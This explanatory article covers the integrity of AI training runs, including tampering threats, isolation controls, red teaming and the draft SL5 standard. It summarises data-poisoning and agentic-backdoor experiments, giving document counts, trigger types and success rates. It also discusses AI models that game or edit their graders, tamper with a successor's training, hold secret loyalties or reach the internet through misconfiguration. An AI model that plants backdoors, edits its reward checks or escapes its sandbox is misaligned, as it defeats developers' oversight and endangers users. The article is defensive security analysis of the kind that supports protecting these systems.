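# Isolated training environments and adversarial robustness testing during AI model training

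## Training runs and the two safeguards

A training run is the process by which a developer turns data into an AI model. For a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, a run takes weeks or months on hundreds or thousands of processors. It uses web pages written by strangers, software from outside suppliers and the work of many employees, and any of these can introduce a change the developer never authorised. Tampering is any unauthorised change to a run's data, code, weights, rewards or test results.

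Developers have two main safeguards. The first is to protect the training process by isolating the systems on which the model trains, cutting or strictly limiting their connections to other networks, people and software. The second is adversarial robustness testing, in which developers attack the model during training to find inputs that make it fail.

### The stages of a training run

A training run produces a model's weights, the numbers, often many billions, that determine what the model computes from a given input. Most companies publish little about how they arrive at theirs. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, documents a whole run, including its data, code and delays. The figures below are for the institute's model with 32 billion weights.

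The work starts with data. For Olmo 3, the institute assembled about 9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) from web pages, academic papers, code and other sources. It then removed duplicates and selected a mix of about 6 trillion. Commercial developers also gather text from the open web. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 describes a crawler that collects public web pages and does not access password-protected ones. Anyone who can publish a web page therefore has some chance of contributing to a model's training data.

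Pretraining comes next and takes up most of the run. The model receives stretches of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss measures how wrong the model was. For a single token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of one in a hundred gives a loss of 4.6. The gradient lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The training program moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this on the next batch of text. Olmo 3's batches held about 8 million tokens, and its pretraining took more than 600,000 updates.

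Many developers then add a shorter stage, midtraining, on more selective material. Olmo 3's midtraining data included a lot of mathematics, code and question answering, and a further stage on long documents followed. According to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), several leading coding models are midtrained on hundreds of billions of tokens, much of it records of agents, or models that use software tools to carry out tasks. Technical reports rarely explain how developers build and filter this data, so outsiders can do little to check it.

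A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably follow requests. Fine-tuning makes it follow them more reliably. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on requests paired with good answers. Preference tuning trains it on pairs of answers, one better than the other, to make the better answer more probable relative to the worse one.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and a grader, often a program that checks a solution or runs tests on code, scores each one. The score is the reward, and the updates make high-reward outputs more probable. Whoever controls the grader therefore has a good deal of control over what the model learns. Increasingly, the model outputs not just text but a series of actions, such as running commands, editing files and calling other programs. Prime Intellect fine-tuned its model *INTELLECT-3* (2025) twice before reinforcement learning,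 first on chat and reasoning and then on tool use in long tasks, with contexts of up to 98,000 tokens.

| Stage of the Olmo 3 run | Training material | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, papers and code | 9.5 days on 512 GPUs, then 35 days on 1,024 |
| Midtraining | 100 billion selected tokens, in each of two parallel runs | about 1.5 days |
| Long-context extension | 100 billion tokens, with many long documents | about 1 day |
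| Supervised fine-tuning | requests with worked answers | about 2 days |
| Preference tuning | pairs of better and worse answers | 18 hours of computing, spread over several days by cluster faults |
| Reinforcement learning | problems with graded answers | about 5 days |

The whole process took about 56 days. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million, assuming a price of $2 per hour for each GPU, the type of chip that does the arithmetic. Another 21 days of reinforcement learning later produced an improved version.

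Each training stage after the first starts from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights at one moment of the run. In an exercise from the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), students add a midtraining stage to a small model and have to edit the script so that fine-tuning loads the midtrained checkpoint instead of the pretrained one. In a large run, the same sort of instruction determines which weights all later training builds on. Checkpoints also let developers resume after a crash, and developers save them often. *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026) reports that the Allen Institute saved a checkpoint at least every 1,000 steps for one small model and published 267 of them.

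Saved checkpoints let developers return to an earlier stage of training when something goes wrong. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes how developers discarded a stretch of fine-tuning after finding that an error had split data points, then returned to an earlier stage and rebuilt the lessons from there. Later, when a secondary loss rose in the newer checkpoints, they restarted from the copy saved at step 2,000. Both faults were accidental, but developers could recover from tampering in the same way if they knew roughly when it happened and nobody had altered the older copy. A series of checkpoints can help them work out when a change occurred. *Represented but misread* (2026) traced a change in models' behaviour step by step, using the copies that some open developers release after each stage of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. However, an unnoticed alteration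 passes into every later checkpoint.

Developers test checkpoints throughout training. For supervised fine-tuning, the Olmo 3 team trained four versions in parallel at different learning rates (the size of the step in each update), then spent about 12 hours evaluating them, merging weights and confirming a checkpoint. Anthropic tests several checkpoints, which it calls snapshots, from various points in training for dangerous capabilities. It bases its final judgement on the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. Because developers use such results to choose what to keep, someone who falsifies a test score can influence a run without changing the data or the code.

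### What an attacker can damage

Information security distinguishes three properties of a system. Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret. For an AI developer, these are chiefly the weights and the training data. Integrity means that data and systems remain authentic and uncorrupted. Availability means that systems work when people need them. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) gives an example of a threat to each: theft of the weights, a backdoor in a leading model, and a flood of traffic that disrupts a data centre. A backdoor is planted behaviour that a model shows only when a particular cue, the trigger, is present.

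Banerjee and Aarne argue that integrity gets the least attention of the three. Outages cost companies revenue immediately, so companies already spend money to prevent them. Theft also drew attention early. In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, published a report on securing model weights, which it called the crown jewels of an AI organisation. Banerjee and Aarne found no comparable framework of threats and security levels for integrity. The problem is also harder in some respects. A reviewer or scanning tool may find a malicious line in ordinary software because it stays in the file, but the effect of a poisoned training example ends up in the weights, where no one can simply read it.

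Integrity is the main concern here, whether the attacker wants to degrade the model's performance or make it serve the attacker's goals. But integrity also depends partly on confidentiality. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) point out that an attacker who can read the weights or training data but not change them may still be able to mount stronger attacks.

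Their taxonomy also separates attacks by when they happen. During training, an attacker may control some of the data or its labels, the weights, or the code, and so change the resulting model. After training, an attacker can manipulate the input without changing the weights. In one well-known case, an image classifier mistakes an altered stop sign for a speed limit sign. With language models, the input may be a jailbreak, which is a user's prompt that gets the model to do what it was trained to refuse. It may also contain a prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or other material the model reads divert it from its user's task.

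An attack on the input often requires no more access than an ordinary user has. An attack on the training run requires some access to the data, the code or the machines, but if it succeeds, every copy of the model carries the change. Backdoors usually involve both the run and the input, since the attacker plants the behaviour during training and has to present the trigger later.

### Two kinds of isolated environment

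People use the phrase "isolated training environment" for two places. The first is the training cluster, the computers that hold the weights and update them. The boundary around it keeps outsiders, unauthorised employees and unvetted software away from the run. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, part of a free guide from a software security nonprofit, recommends separating the training environment from the one in which engineers collect and process data. It also notes that sensitive data usually sits in the deployed system in ordinary software, but typically sits in the development environment in AI. Securing only the public-facing product therefore leaves that data unprotected.

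The other place is the sandbox, a confined virtual computer that carries out the model's actions during training or testing. Its boundary, by contrast, keeps the effects of those actions inside. In one biology test of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic gave the model a containerised environment (a walled-off software workspace) with standard scientific programs, one GPU and two hours of tool use. Prime Intellect runs its own sandbox service.

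The model's weights are kept on the training cluster, outside the sandbox. During reinforcement learning, machines in the cluster compute the model's next action, such as a command to run a program. The sandbox executes the command and sends back the output, which the model uses to compute its next action. This repeats until the task ends. A grader then works out the reward, and the cluster updates the weights. The sandbox is therefore connected to the cluster by design, and what happens in it affects the weights. It can fail in two ways that matter for integrity. Someone or something inside may falsify the results that the grader reads, or may break out and reach systems outside the sandbox.

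### The two safeguards in RAND's guide

In February 2026, RAND published a broader guide to AI security for developers, security staff and policymakers. *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt et al., 2026) lists protective measures, or controls, for every phase of a system's life and includes a questionnaire for identifying the ones relevant to a given user. The part of the guide arranged by phase, *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, divides that life into design, develop, deploy and operate phases. Training belongs to the develop phase, which RAND diagrams as pretraining, fine-tuning and evaluation, with arrows in both directions between them.

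Both safeguards appear in the same short table of controls for that phase of the guide.

| | Segmenting training environments | Red-team campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer does | separates and isolates the environments in which models train | attacks the model with adversarial techniques, to test and improve its robustness |
| Threats RAND expects it to reduce | weak points in the supply chain, security misconfiguration, theft of the model | manipulated inputs, data poisoning, denial of service |
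| RAND's reason | it reduces unauthorised access and limits the harm a compromised component can do to training | simulated attacks expose weaknesses, and fixing them can make the model more resilient |

Red teaming means having people or software attack one's own system to find its weaknesses. Data poisoning means tampering with a model by placing chosen examples in its training data. RAND does not list poisoning among the threats that segmentation reduces, which makes sense because a poisoned web page arrives through the data pipeline, and the developer keeps that open on purpose. OWASP does count a separate training environment as a help against poisoning, because it lets the developer apply controls to whatever enters from less protected areas. The two positions are compatible, since a boundary helps against poison that someone adds after collection or that a check at the boundary can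 recognise, but does little about the rest.

RAND seems to overrate red teaming as a defense against the same threat, because testers who do not know a backdoor's trigger may well never find it. The same table lists controls aimed more directly at poisoning, including limiting who can access the training environment and monitoring the training loss for anomalies.

RAND ranked the controls by how much risk each could remove, using a weighted sum of the threats each control addresses. Segmentation ranks second of five and red teaming fourth. The ranking doesn't measure which controls have prevented incidents, and RAND offers it only as a starting point.

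Network boundaries and red teaming recur in all four phases, not just training. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls*, the minimum for any system, already include segmented networks and a rule that only authorised people may start or modify training. During evaluation, the guide adds a check that nobody has tampered with the test data or the model's code, since tampering could make the results unreliable. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) similarly places secure training in the model-building stage and security testing in a later verification stage.

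A developer can succeed at one safeguard and fail at the other. A training run that no one has tampered with can still produce a model that fails against the first competent jailbreak, because that weakness comes from ordinary training on ordinary data. A model can also withstand every attack its testers try and still carry a backdoor, if none of them used its trigger. Vassilev and colleagues note that no formal security proofs exist for widely used machine-learning algorithms, whereas much of modern cryptography relies on algorithms proven secure under stated conditions. They add that most defences are adopted because they appear to work in practice.

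## What counts as tampering with a training run

Engineers edit code, swap datasets, adjust rewards and overwrite checkpoints every day during training, so whether a change counts as tampering depends mainly on whether it was authorised. In a well-run company, written rules specify who may make each change and who must review it. A tamperer breaks those rules, or gets past them by hiding what a change does. Banerjee and Aarne cover both cases when they define AI integrity as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications".

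An attacker can change five things, and the access needed differs for each.

| Target | What tampering can look like | Access the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Data | planted web pages; altered examples in a fine-tuning set | often none for web pages; usually an insider's for fine-tuning sets |
| Training code | faults that spoil or stall the updates; a deliberately weakened data filter | permission to edit the code or use shared machines |
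| Weights | altered numbers in a checkpoint; a poisoned checkpoint put in place of the real one | the storage that holds the checkpoints |
| Reward signal | a changed grader; floods of dishonest user ratings | the grader, or only user accounts if ratings feed into training |
| Test results | false scores; altered test questions | the evaluation systems |

Training data gives attackers the most opportunities to tamper with a run. Some datasets are just lists of web addresses, and OWASP warns that the content at an address can change after the dataset is released. Fine-tuning data mostly comes from private sources, so poisoning it usually takes an insider. Banerjee and Aarne expect these insider attacks to succeed more often than attacks through public text, because an insider can study the developer's filters. They also suspect that developers vet fine-tuning data less strictly.

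Rewards are easier to overlook. OWASP asks developers to keep reward functions and human feedback under version control and restrict who can edit them. These controls don't fully protect a developer who trains on ratings from the public, because a group of users could give good ratings to bad answers without breaking into anything.

### Hard cases

An honest bug is not tampering, though it can do the same damage. OWASP uses the word more broadly, to cover both unauthorised modifications and mistakes. The broader meaning suits controls such as checksums, which are short numbers computed from a file's contents. A file's checksum changes when the file does, so it reveals an alteration whatever the reason. The distinction matters once someone finds the fault, because engineers can fix a bug and carry on, but after sabotage they also have to suspect everything else the same person touched.

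A developer also does not tamper with its own run by openly choosing one-sided data. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of a model that favours the Chinese Communist Party. The slant counts as tampering if an outsider planted it. If the developer's management chose it through the usual process, it is a policy, and users may object to it on those grounds. The model's weights could be identical in both cases. Because tampering depends on how the weights were produced, tests of a finished model can raise suspicion of it but cannot confirm it or rule it out without records of the run.

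Suppose the chief executive orders an engineer to train in a hidden preference for the executive's own interests. If authority simply means rank, the change is authorised. Banerjee and Aarne's phrase "secret or unauthorized" still covers it because it is secret. That seems right, since the company's rules never allowed the change, its board and customers never agreed to it, and the secrecy exists to stop them from objecting. Executives are also hard to stop in practice because they can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence the review that ought to catch them.

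In reinforcement learning, a borderline case arises when a model learns to write code that passes the grader's tests without solving the problem. This is not tampering, because the developer wrote a poor grader and the training program rewarded what that grader measured. But if the model edits the tests or the record of their results from inside its sandbox, it has changed the reward signal without permission, which is tampering whether or not the model can be said to have intentions.

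Public text is the hardest case to classify, because people are free to write what they like on their own web pages and the developer's crawler collects it without their asking. An essayist who hopes that future models will absorb an argument is not tampering, but someone who writes pages to plant a hidden behaviour is, since no developer who understood the pages would have accepted them. A company that floods the web with praise for its products so that chatbots will recommend them falls somewhere in between.

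### Sabotage and subversion

Banerjee and Aarne also sort attacks by what they do to the model. Sabotage makes the model less capable, less reliable or more expensive to run. Subversion, which they divide into three forms, makes the model advance the attacker's interests.

Systematic bias is a consistent slant in a model's answers, such as sympathy for one government. Some researchers consider it the least worrying form of tampering, because evaluators can find it by asking about sensitive topics often enough. They add that what counts as neutral is itself a matter of political argument.

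Backdoors are a narrower form of tampering. Banerjee and Aarne describe a coding model that inserts security flaws only when it detects signs of a US government project, and a military drone that fails to engage any target bearing a certain mark.

A model with a secret loyalty pursues the attacker's aims across many situations without needing a trigger, and adapts its behaviour to avoid discovery. The attacker might plant this loyalty with the same poisoned data as a simple backdoor, and the main difference would be how capable the model is. Banerjee and Aarne rank this as the most serious long-term threat. In 2026, they judged that models still lacked the situational awareness and agency that a secret loyalty requires but might gain them in the near future.

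### Who might do it

Banerjee and Aarne think states are the most likely attackers. A state can pay for long operations, exploit software flaws that no one else has found, compromise a supplier or recruit an employee. Its main restraint is the diplomatic damage it would suffer if caught.

Insiders already have access that a state would have to acquire. They may act out of ideology or personal grievance, or because a foreign intelligence service has recruited them. An executive has more authority to misuse, but a junior engineer who works on the training code or data every day can make changes that attract less attention.

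Outsiders with no access to a developer's systems can still plant text in public sources that may be collected for training. Banerjee and Aarne put terrorist groups, which have limited money and skill, in this category. Such attackers cannot tell whether their text will survive filtering, enter the dataset or have the effect they want. Ordinary criminals are less likely to try this because theft and ransom pay better.

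An AI system could also tamper with the training of its successor. Developers already use models to write code, and many aim to automate AI research, so the system would not need to break in. If it had goals its developers did not intend, it could try to pass them on. A compromised model might also corrupt a successor through the synthetic training data it produces, even without access to the successor's code. Banerjee and Aarne thought that models at the time of writing probably lacked the ability to carry out a deliberate attack of this kind, but expected models to gain it soon.

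These rankings are judgements about motive and means, since there are too few public cases to count. The two best-reported cases both involve insiders with private motives, though such people may just be more likely to get caught than others who try.

### The ByteDance intern

In October 2024 ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, confirmed that an intern had maliciously interfered with model training that summer. According to TechNode's *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training* (2024), the company said its online services and other commercial projects were unaffected. It called rumours of 8,000 affected GPUs and millions of dollars in losses exaggerated.

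ByteDance dismissed the intern, Tian Keyu, in August and was suing him in Beijing by late November. It sought 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). The company alleged that he had tampered with a research project's code in June and July because he was unhappy with how the team allocated resources. Insurance Journal (2024) noted that it is unusual for a company to sue an intern and to seek so large a sum.

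The court awarded ByteDance far less. It treated the matter as a breach of contract and ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan and give up his internship pay, according to Yang's (2026) report on the Chinese news site DoNews, *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒*. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending in October 2026.

In a podcast that month, Tian said he had asked GPT, OpenAI's model, to write a program that stopped or froze another intern's jobs, and that he had used it about five times in ten days. He said he did this because the other intern kept stopping colleagues' jobs and the managers did nothing. He denied poisoning anything.

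Former colleagues published a long technical report the same day that describes something much worse. According to the summary in Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026), the report says that hidden code changes began in March 2024 and continued until 30 July, when colleagues caught Tian in the act. Some of the changes allegedly made the damage look like unreliable hardware. The report names two affected projects, a small study of image generation and a more important video model. iFeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) checked the three named witnesses and found that two were joint first authors of the video project. This supports the claim that the report came from former colleagues, but it doesn't confirm each allegation. Tian had not responded to the report when Huxiu published its article.

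The two versions describe different kinds of attack. Stopping a job is mainly an attack on availability, because it wastes time and computing but the developer can restart from a checkpoint and get much the same model. Code that quietly spoils the updates attacks integrity, since it changes what the model becomes. Banerjee and Aarne consider bugs planted in training infrastructure quite plausible but leave them out of their analysis. If the colleagues' account is accurate, one intern disrupted training for more than four months, which suggests that such bugs deserve more attention.

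A second case in China involved open destruction. Sing Tao Headline's *AI算法工程師做內鬼 17小時清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026) reports that in September 2024 an engineer in Beijing used an old login to enter a server cluster his department had left and start a deletion that ran for 17 hours before anyone stopped it. The company lost 89 terabytes of files, including training material and models, and its training system stopped working. Prosecutors said he wanted storage space for work he was secretly running for someone else. He received five years and ten months in prison, and his appeal failed.

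### Planting a backdoor from outside

Both men had accounts on their employer's machines. An outsider has to tamper with the training data instead, and researchers long assumed that this would get harder as models grew. Earlier experiments let the attacker control a fixed share of the data, typically 0.1%. For a model trained on 5 trillion tokens, that would mean planting 5 billion tokens.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the success of a poisoning attack depends on the share of poisoned documents in the training data or only on their number. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a ratio that earlier research found makes the best use of a given amount of computing. They also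 trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

The planted behaviour was to produce gibberish when the trigger phrase appeared and to write normally otherwise. The researchers measured success by comparing the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a perplexity of 50 means as much uncertainty as an even choice among 50 tokens. The researchers counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50, because the text was by then noticeably degraded.

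The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. The attack worked about equally well on both, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

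Two further sets of experiments showed the same pattern. In one, Souly and colleagues resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, they fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

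One possible reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the dilution. The number of updates that include poisoned examples also seems to matter. When each batch contained many poisoned examples, the attack needed more of them in total.

These experiments don't show that 250 documents would corrupt a leading commercial model. The largest model tested had 13 billion weights, and the models were trained on about 20 tokens per weight, much less than many developers use. Olmo 3's pretraining used about 170. Banerjee and Aarne take the result to suggest that a small number of documents could poison a model of any size, but that is an extrapolation. Gibberish is also an easy behaviour to plant and to notice, and Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviours would need more poisoned data. They did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would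 survive later fine-tuning, and in the language experiment further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

The number of documents is unlikely to be the main obstacle for an attacker. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and others that someone could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia. That would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a public pretraining dataset, which is well over a thousand times the share that sufficed for the 13-billion-parameter model. Banerjee and Aarne report a case outside the laboratory, in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator used text in public code repositories in 2025 to plant a way around the safety training of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model. Outsiders would need DeepSeek's training records to confirm how much of the effect came from that text.

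### A harmful backdoor that survives fine-tuning

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) partly answers two of the questions that Souly and colleagues left open. Hu, Hu and colleagues tested whether poison in pretraining data alone could make a finished agent take a harmful action. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, then put each through clean supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning to produce an agent that runs commands on a computer. The planted behaviour was to download and run a program the attacker chose.

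The team compared two triggers. One was a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The other was an ordinary-looking file path that could turn up on a victim's own machine, so the attacker wouldn't need to do anything after the poisoning. The team gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted the attack as successful if at least one attempt produced the harmful command.

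| Model size | Ordinary file path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These figures are for models whose training data was 0.1% poisoned, measured after all three stages of clean training. Without the trigger, these models almost never produced the command. Models trained without poison never produced it, even with the trigger. So the poison caused the behaviour, and the clean training did not remove it.

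But 0.1% of this dataset is about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues cut the poison to 2,500 documents, the rare string's success rate in the largest model fell from 20% to 1.4% (both figures come from single runs). They did not report a similar test for the file path, the more dangerous trigger. The two papers are consistent if a simple behaviour takes a few hundred documents to implant and a harmful action by a trained agent takes many more to work reliably. Even a 1.4% success rate could matter for an agent with millions of users, though each user would still have to encounter the trigger.

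Hu and colleagues expect leading models to be at least as vulnerable, because attack success rose with model size in every comparison. But their largest model is tiny by commercial standards, and their training had no midtraining, a stage that might strengthen or weaken a backdoor. The harmful command was a fixed piece of text. It is unknown whether poisoned data could teach an agent more flexible behavior, such as adding a different subtle flaw to each program it edits.

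### Why tampering is harder to find in a model than in software

An engineer who suspects tampering in ordinary software can look up who changed each line and can often rebuild the program to see whether the result matches. Both methods also work on training code, but they work badly on the weights, which have no readable lines to trace.

It is also difficult to compare a model with an approved copy during training. Every update changes the weights, so, as Banerjee and Aarne point out, there is no stable version to check them against. Repeating the run doesn't help, because the same data and code usually produce slightly different weights each time. A developer could instead save a full record of every update, but for Olmo 3, with 32 billion weights at two bytes each and more than 600,000 updates, the weights alone would fill about 38 petabytes. Once training ends, a developer can use a checksum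 to confirm that the deployed model is the one they approved, but not that the approved model was free of tampering.

Ordinary tests do little to detect backdoors. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the poisoned models with 4 billion weights averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, while the clean one averaged 58.3%. Testers cannot try every possible trigger, and searching the data for the trigger may also fail. Banerjee and Aarne cite research on "inductive backdoors", in which a model works out both the trigger and the behaviour from examples that contain neither, so even a perfect search for either in the data would find nothing.

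Some tampering leaves clear traces. If an attacker sets many weights to zero, the zeros are visible, and adding random noise makes the loss jump above the values logged at earlier checkpoints. Banerjee and Aarne conclude that developers can detect sabotage fairly easily by monitoring performance. This holds for a sudden drop from a known level, but it is less convincing for faults present from the start of a run, because no one knows how good the model would otherwise have been. Training runs also stall and fail for innocent reasons, such as the cluster faults during Olmo 3's preference tuning, and engineers who see a disappointing result will usually look for a bad setting or a broken machine before they suspect a colleague.

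## Isolating the training cluster from outsiders and insiders

A developer who cannot reliably find tampering in a finished model has good reason to keep it out in the first place. The argument for isolating the training cluster has four steps:

1. The training run fixes how the model behaves.
2. Changes made during the run are hard to find later.
3. Making such a change requires a path into the run.
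4. Closing paths is more reliable than finding changes.

### Objections to the argument

Every deployed copy of a model starts from the weights that the training run produced. Companies that deploy the model can still shape its behavior with instructions and further fine-tuning, but later training doesn't reliably remove what an attacker put in the weights. The backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted in pretraining data survived three stages of clean training.

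Some changes are easy to find, such as zeroed weights or edits that make the loss jump suddenly. The argument for isolation depends only on the most dangerous changes being hard to find, and backdoors currently are. A reliable test for backdoors would give developers much less reason to isolate the cluster against tampering, though they would still want to prevent theft.

A developer who isolates a training cluster still has to leave open two paths that attackers can use. Training data must come in from outside, and poisoned pages come in with it. Employees must be able to change the code and the data, and some of the most likely attackers are employees. Isolation alone doesn't stop attacks through either path, but it makes both paths easier to control. If all outside data enters at one point, the developer can screen it there. If only thirty people can edit the training code, the developer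 can vet them and log what they do, which would be much harder with a staff of thousands.

The most debatable claim is that closing paths is more reliable than detection, because nobody has counted how many attacks isolation has blocked and how many detection has caught. The best reason to believe it is that engineers can test a closed path directly. They can try a connection and see whether it fails, or list every account that can write to the checkpoint store. Detection is harder to test fully because no one can list every possible trigger.

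Closed network paths sometimes reopen by mistake. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, describes network controls meant to ensure that breaking into one workload or service would not by itself give access to the internet. On 20 September one of the company's models reached the internet through a misconfiguration, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026). A developer therefore has to keep testing its boundaries after building them.

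The argument for isolation is strong against outsiders who attack over a network, weaker against insiders, and weaker still against poisoned web pages. A practical objection is that isolation slows research, and how serious this is depends on what the controls involve.

### How the controls work

The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) combines most of the controls below to resist the most capable state attackers. Many of the controls are much older than large language models.

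Network segmentation divides a developer's computers into zones, with a gateway at each border that blocks any connection not on a list of permitted ones. A developer might let the machines that prepare data write to the cluster's storage, but give the office network, where people read email, no connection to the cluster. If an employee then opens a malicious attachment, the attacker controls an office laptop but still has to break through at least one more border to reach the cluster. Some gateways also enforce the direction of traffic in hardware, so that data can enter a zone but cannot leave by the same link.

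Least privilege applies the same idea to accounts. Each person or program gets only the permissions needed for the current task and loses them when the task ends. OpenAI reported cutting back standing privileges, which are permissions an account holds all the time. The engineer in Beijing deleted his company's files with an old login that, under least privilege, would have stopped working when his department left the cluster.

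Some people need powerful permissions, but two-person approval can make their sensitive commands wait until a second authorised person agrees. Software can enforce this by requiring two separate logins, or by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person's part works alone. Rotating the pairs makes collusion harder. This rule might have stopped the ByteDance intern early, if his former colleagues are right that he hid harmful changes in the code. The second person would have had to understand the code well enough to recognise those changes as harmful. The rule also does little against an executive who can override it.

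A training cluster can require signed code, so that nothing runs unless someone has approved it, whereas most computers run any program that isn't blocked. After a review, the developer computes a cryptographic checksum of the program and signs it with a private key. Before running the program, the machine recomputes the checksum and uses the matching public key to check it against the signature. If they don't match, the machine refuses to run the program. This prevents an intruder who gets onto a training machine from running their own tools, and an insider from adding an edit that nobody reviewed. The signature proves only that someone approved the code, and that person may have been wrong.

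These checks fail if an attacker controls the software that performs them, so they have to start in the hardware. A hardware root of trust is a small part of a chip that holds a secret key, which the manufacturer installs and software outside that part cannot read. When the chip starts up, it computes a checksum of its firmware (the low-level software built into it) and signs it with that key. Another machine can compare the signed checksum with the expected value before it sends the chip any weights or data. Engineers call this exchange attestation. A chip with altered firmware would give the wrong checksum, and a counterfeit chip could not produce the right signature.

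An air gap is the most drastic form of segmentation. The protected network has no connection to any outside network, so people have to carry data across on drives. Fortune (2024) reported that Microsoft had put a model based on GPT-4 on an air-gapped cloud for US intelligence agencies. A senior executive said it was the first major language model to run fully separated from the internet. This is a precedent for using a finished model behind an air gap, which is easier than training one there because a training run needs a steady supply of new data and code.

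An air gap does not isolate a computer completely. In *OpenAI Researcher Warns Air-Gapped Computers Can Talk Through Heat. Technically, He's Right*, Dellinger (2026) reports a warning from Noam Brown of OpenAI that air-gapped computers can communicate through heat, but argues that more realistic threats deserve attention first. Signalling through heat needs cooperating software on both machines, so it would be more useful to a program or model already inside than to an outsider trying to get in.

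Outside data enters an air-gapped cluster through a staging area, a set of machines physically separate from the internal network. Automated detectors there scan the data for poison and other hostile content. Data that passes moves to the cluster, while flagged data stays in quarantine, where people review all of it or a sample. The developer records which detector version scanned which data so that it can rescan old data when detectors improve.

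Banerjee and Aarne describe other controls that address only tampering. Write-once storage lets people add and read training data but not overwrite it, and repeated checksums confirm that nothing has changed. Signed checkpoints protect against a model swap, in which an attacker trains a poisoned model elsewhere and replaces the real weights with its weights. Banerjee and Aarne also suggest dividing work on the data filters between separate teams, so that no single insider knows how to write poisoned data that passes every filter. They concede that this could make the filters worse, because secrecy slows the teams down.

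### RAND's levels and the draft SL5 standard

"SL5" is short for Security Level 5, the top of a scale that RAND (2024) introduced in its report on securing model weights. RAND interviewed 32 experts and defined five levels by the kind of attacker a developer could expect to stop:

- Level 1: amateurs
- Level 2: professionals making opportunistic attempts
- Level 3: criminal syndicates and insiders
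- Level 4: standard operations by leading state agencies
- Level 5: top-priority operations by the most capable states

All five levels concern theft of the weights. RAND left integrity out of its scope, so a high rating is weak evidence that a developer could keep poisoned data out of a training run. Leading developers' current practices do not reach level 5, according to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page from the SL5 Task Force, the nonprofit behind the draft standard.

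The draft widens the goal from preventing theft to protecting confidentiality, integrity and availability. Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years, with a budget of up to $1 billion and skills years ahead of anything public. They have in mind a developer close to automating AI research, whose models would be worth that much effort to steal or sabotage. This first version, from March 2026, covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. It treats misaligned models as insider threats but leaves specific protections against them to later versions.

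The outer part of the design, the SL5 Network, is air-gapped and can cover several sites. It contains weight enclaves, each within a single facility, which hold every system that handles the protected weights directly. Training, fine-tuning and running the model all happen there, as does research that examines the weights. Only signed code runs in an enclave, and nobody may program there interactively.

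Thiergart and colleagues relax that rule in the outer network so that researchers can test ideas quickly. When a model writes and runs its own experiments, its weights stay in the enclave while its code runs on a confined machine outside it. An unreviewed program that fails or misbehaves therefore has no direct access to the weights.

All of this equipment sits in rooms built to an adapted version of the US rules for handling secret intelligence. Wireless devices are forbidden, and staff enter through pairs of interlocking doors that stop anyone from following them in. Two people with the highest internal clearance must always be present. Racks that process protected weights need shielding that cuts radio emissions by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power, because a skilled eavesdropper can extract information from those emissions. The shielding guards only against theft, while the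 door and staffing rules also guard against tampering.

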